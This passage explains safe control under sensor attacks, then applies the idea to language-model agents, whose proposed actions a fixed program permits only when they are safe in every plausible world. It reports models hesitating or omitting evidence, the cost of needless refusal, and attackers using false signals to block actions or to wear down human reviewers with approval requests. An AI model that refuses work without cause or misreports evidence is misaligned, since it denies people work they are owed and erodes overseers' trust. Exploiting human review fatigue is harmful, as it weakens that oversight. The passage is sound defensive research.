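where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The margin can shrink by at most a fraction γ per step, so it never becomes negative. If the machine starts outside the safe range, the same condition moves it back towards that range.

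Suppose the vehicle has a speed limit of 15 m/s, so the margin h is 15 minus its speed. At 10 m/s, the margin is 5. With γ = 0.2, the next margin must be at least 4, so the vehicle can accelerate to at most 11 m/s in that step.

Tan and colleagues give two conditions under which a controller can stay safe against every attack on f sensors. They assume the system is f-sparse observable and has more than 2f sensors.

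1. If some group of n − 2f sensors cannot tell two states apart, those states must have the same safety margin, both now and at every later step under the same inputs.
2. For every state, there must be an input that satisfies the inequality above.

The number n − 2f appears because each plausible state fits at least n − f sensors, so any two plausible states fit at least n − 2f of the same sensors. The first condition ensures that all plausible states have the same margin. The controller can then pick any one of them and calculate a safe input for it, and that input will also be safe for the true state.

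The speed limit meets the first condition. With n = 5 and f = 1, the relevant groups have three sensors. Only one such group, the three velocity sensors, leaves anything undetermined. Those sensors determine the vehicle's speed but not its position, so the speed limit is enforceable even though the position is uncertain.

A position limit fails the condition because whether a shared safe input exists depends on the readings, so the designer cannot guarantee one in advance. Suppose the vehicle must stop before a barrier at 100 m and could be at either 20 m or 70 m. Braking as if it were at 70 m is safe in both cases, although the vehicle will stop 50 m too early if it is really at 20 m. But the attacker chooses the false position. If that reading were 99 m, it would imply that the vehicle is too close to the barrier to stop, and no input would be safe for both positions.

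For such cases, Tan and colleagues propose a safety filter that works with the readings as they arrive. It changes the command planned by the vehicle's ordinary controller only as much as needed for the inequality to hold for every plausible state. The vehicle stays safe if all the plausible states start inside the safe range and the filter finds such a command at every step.

### The filter in simulation

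Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle that can move in any direction on a plane. Eight sensors measured its position and velocity along two axes, with two sensors for each of the four quantities. If an attacker controls one sensor, the two conditions guarantee that the vehicle can obey a limit on both velocities.

They then tested an attack on three sensors, too many for a guarantee in advance, because an attack on both sensors for one position would leave no way to determine that position. The attacker falsified one sensor for each position and one for the first velocity, using readings from an imaginary vehicle that followed the same laws of motion. The first axis had a true and a false version, as did the position on the second axis, and the readings fitted every combination, so the filter found four plausible states. The filter kept all four within the position and velocity limits and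 changed the planned commands only when necessary.

The list of possibilities was short partly because the false readings contradicted honest ones. The estimator could rule out that both sensors for one position were corrupted, because only one more corruption would then have been allowed, which could not explain the two other contradictions. An attacker who tries to stay hidden by keeping the false readings consistent with each other may therefore leave fewer possibilities than the worst case allows.

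Eight sensors with three corrupted give 56 groups to check, but the number grows quickly with more sensors. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, avoid listing every group. They split the state into parts, as Mao and colleagues did, and calculate a cautious bound on the safety condition directly from the readings. This is faster, but the bound can force larger changes to the planned command than safety requires. A second version does more of the search to reduce this excess.

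Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) extend the filter to machines whose equations are not linear in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*. They simulated a steered vehicle that had to stay within 3 units of a centre line. Five sensors measured its two position coordinates, its heading, and its distance and direction from a fixed point. A remote controller relied only on the two coordinate sensors, and an attacker falsified both. Without the filter, the vehicle left the permitted band while the controller's data showed it following the planned path. The filter, which used all five sensors, kept the vehicle inside the band.

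The guarantee for nonlinear systems again holds only if the filter always finds a safe input, which is hard to check in advance. If the system is 2f-sparse observable, both the ambiguity and this problem disappear, at least when the equations are exact.

### When all but one sensor may be corrupted

The list of plausible states can be useful even when most of the sensors are false. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (Niazi, Chong and colleagues) describes a method that works with up to n − 1 of n sensors corrupted, even if the attacker switches to different sensors at every step. But it returns a set that contains the true state rather than a single estimate.

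The method needs three things.

- Any group of n − f sensors must be enough to determine the state. If f = n − 1, every sensor must be able to do this alone.
- The designer must know a range that contains the starting state.
- Both the measurement noise and the random disturbances to the machine must have known limits.

At each step, the estimator uses the equations of motion to predict where the state could be. It narrows this prediction using each sensor's reading, keeps the states on which a large enough group of sensors agrees, and combines the results from all the groups.

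Niazi and colleagues give an example with one unknown number and three sensors, each accurate to within 0.1. The prediction allows any value from −20 to 20, and the true value is 4. An attacker makes two sensors read about −6. If two sensors may be corrupted, any one of the three could be the only correct one, so the value could be either between −6.12 and −5.90 or between 3.83 and 4.03.

If only one of the three sensors may be corrupted, the estimator can require two to agree. When the attacker falsifies just the first sensor, the answer narrows to between 3.88 and 4.03.

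The method limits the size of a false value because it discards any reading that the prediction excludes, such as 500. But the attacker can place a false possibility anywhere between −20 and 20, so a controller that must react to any value above 10 can face a false alarm at every step. The number of pieces in the set can also grow over time, exponentially in the worst case. Merging overlapping pieces reduces computation but makes the set larger. Niazi and colleagues leave open how to bound the set's size when more than half the sensors are corrupted.

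If up to two of three record-counting tools are corrupted (f = 2), at least one still reports the true count. An agent that deletes the old backup only if all three report 1,000,000 is therefore safe, but one false count can prevent the deletion.

### Choosing an action that is safe in every possible world

Agents usually choose between separate actions, such as deleting or copying, rather than setting a braking force that can vary smoothly. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that manage servers and databases. An operator lists the situations, called "worlds", that could explain what the agent sees, and marks which actions are safe in each. Language models suggest actions and cite evidence, but a fixed program decides.

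The program removes a world from the list only if at least f + 1 independent sources contradict it. It allows a change only if it is safe in every remaining world. If no change qualifies, the program runs a read-only check that might distinguish between those worlds, or refers the decision to a person.

He and Yu's main example is a database with one primary server, which accepts new data, and two replicas. The primary stops answering. If it has crashed, the agent should promote a replica to take over. If it is still running but a network fault has made it unreachable, promotion would leave two primaries accepting conflicting data. The program blocks promotion while both explanations remain possible, and queries the server's management interface and a separate service that records which server is the primary.

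Checking the worlds two at a time would not be enough. Suppose actions A and B are safe in the first world, B and C in the second, and A and C in the third. Every pair of worlds has a safe action in common, but no action is safe in all three.

This method is safe if at most f sources are false. Only false evidence can contradict the true world, so the true world stays on the list, and any action that is safe in every world on the list is safe in the true one. Unlike the guarantee for the linear vehicle, the proof doesn't require equations of motion, and it holds however poorly the language models reason.

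It does require that the operator's list include the true world, and that the rules, the lists of safe actions and the record of which sources are independent all be correct. He and Yu prove safety under these assumptions, but not that the agent will ever find an action it can take. A series of safe actions can also leave the agent with no safe way to continue. For instance, an agent that keeps making backup copies could fill the disk.

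### Deletion waits, copying proceeds

In the backup example, suppose two tools report 1,000,000 records and the third reports 940,000. If f = 1, only 1,000,000 is plausible, and deletion can go ahead. But if the company discovers that one stolen password gives access to two of the tools, f must be 2, and both counts are plausible.

| Action | If the new copy is complete | If 60,000 records are missing |
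|---|---|---|
| Delete the old backup | Safe | Loses the records |
| Copy any missing records again | Safe, but wastes time | Safe, and repairs the copy |
| Compare the two copies | Safe | Safe |
| Keep both copies | Safe, but costs storage | Safe |

The agent must not delete yet, but it can copy again without knowing which tool is false. The second row is correct only if the copying program cannot alter the old backup or overwrite good records. The agent still has to confirm the result before deleting, because a corrupted copying tool could report success without copying anything.

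He and Yu's program also requires f + 1 independent sources to confirm the reason for an action. This prevents actions that are safe but pointless, such as taking a healthy server out of service. In one of their tests, removing this requirement caused no unsafe actions, but the program allowed all five unjustified actions instead of just one. A designer might relax the requirement for copying, where an unnecessary run only wastes time.

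### What happened in tests

In a pilot with five language models and 40 cases, the first version of He and Yu's program allowed no unsafe actions, but it also blocked the agent in all 19 cases where it should have acted. It ran none of the 549 checks that the models requested. It also discarded 95 valid pieces of reasoning because the models that supplied them had voted to wait or investigate. The later version accepts a model's evidence even if the model recommends caution.

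With read-only checks, live models resolved all nine cases that called for action in a new set of 36. Without the checks, they resolved four of the nine. He and Yu then ran the full program repeatedly with three combinations of models. In 465 runs where their assumptions held, it allowed no unsafe actions and completed 133 of the 135 actions needed. These runs repeated the same 31 cases, which He and Yu wrote themselves, so they are weaker evidence than 465 different incidents would be.

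The other five cases were designed to break an assumption, for example by leaving the true world off the list or corrupting too many sources. The program allowed unsafe actions in 47 of these 75 runs, and the models held back in the other 28.

That hesitation is not a dependable safeguard. In another experiment, live models repeatedly omitted evidence that they needed to submit, so the program completed only 60 of 80 necessary actions. When He and Yu let fixed code supply the missing deductions, the program completed all 80. But one case contained a faulty safety rule. The models had not applied it in any of the 20 runs, which happened to prevent harm, while the code applied it every time and allowed 20 unsafe actions.

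The world can also change between a check and an action. An early version of He and Yu's method allowed an unsafe action because the system changed while the agent was collecting evidence. They fixed this by requiring all the evidence to describe the same version of the system. Some actions also need a final check as they take effect. For a deletion, the safest design is to lock the new copy, verify it and delete the old one before releasing the lock.

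### Refusing or taking a reversible step

Refusal is cheap in the backup example. If storage costs $200 a month and losing the records would cost $1 million, a month's delay pays for itself if it removes a 0.02% risk of the loss. Refusal does more harm when the current situation is already harmful. A vehicle that receives no new command may keep moving towards a barrier, and a database with a crashed primary stays unavailable until something replaces it.

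He and Yu measured such a delay on a real database cluster. Their program took 57 to 67 seconds to promote a new primary after the old one failed, including 35 seconds waiting for the failed primary's claim to be in charge to expire. The cluster's automatic system took about 10 seconds. When a network fault only hid the primary, their program waited, and the primary continued to accept data. The cluster's existing software prevented two primaries throughout, so this test shows the delay from the extra check more clearly than its benefit.

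A reversible step can reduce the cost of waiting. The company could disconnect the old backup from everyday use and keep it in cheaper storage for 30 days. This is safe whether or not the new copy is complete, as long as the agent cannot erase the stored version early. Deleting the backup after 30 days is still irreversible and needs the same evidence as deleting it immediately. Otherwise, an attacker could get it deleted by keeping the false counts in place for a month.

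### Buying another signal or asking a person

Another signal helps only if it would differ between the plausible states and does not share a source with the existing signals. With f = 2, the agent can rule out a count once three independent tools contradict it. Two tools already contradict 940,000, and one contradicts 1,000,000. Two more independent tools are always enough, because they bring the total to five, again 2f + 1, and at least three of those must be honest. If the first new tool reports 1,000,000, the agent can stop, because three tools then contradict 940,000.

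A person can investigate possibilities not on the list, but is slower and can also be wrong. Someone who reads the same false migration log as the tools adds no independent evidence. In their tests, He and Yu count a correct decision to wait as a success, so they don't measure whether a person would then make the right choice.

An attacker can exploit this caution. One false count may be enough to keep two worlds plausible and stop the deletion, and the attacker can repeat this for every task. He and Yu's database example has the same weakness. It uses three sources and assumes that two may be false, so the program removes a world only when all three contradict it. A single false source can therefore block an urgent promotion.

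Frequent refusals can also weaken human review, the last safeguard. If each refusal sends a request to a person, the attacker can create dozens of harmless disputes before attempting a harmful action. Anthropic's study of approval requests found that people catch fewer dangerous commands as they handle more requests. Operators may also switch the check off because it constantly interrupts them.

If honest signals are accurate, having at least 2f + 1 independent signals about the disputed fact prevents this kind of blocking. The agent can use them to determine which tool returned a false value and stop using it, so an attacker who attempts blocking may lose that tool. Niazi and colleagues suggest removing sensors identified as corrupted when the attacker cannot switch to new ones.

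If the agent cannot get enough signals, the designer can limit how many checks it runs and how often it interrupts a person. When the agent reaches either limit, it should fall back on an action that is safe in every plausible case, such as keeping both backups. If it instead approved the deletion after a long enough wait, the attacker could get the deletion approved by prolonging the dispute.
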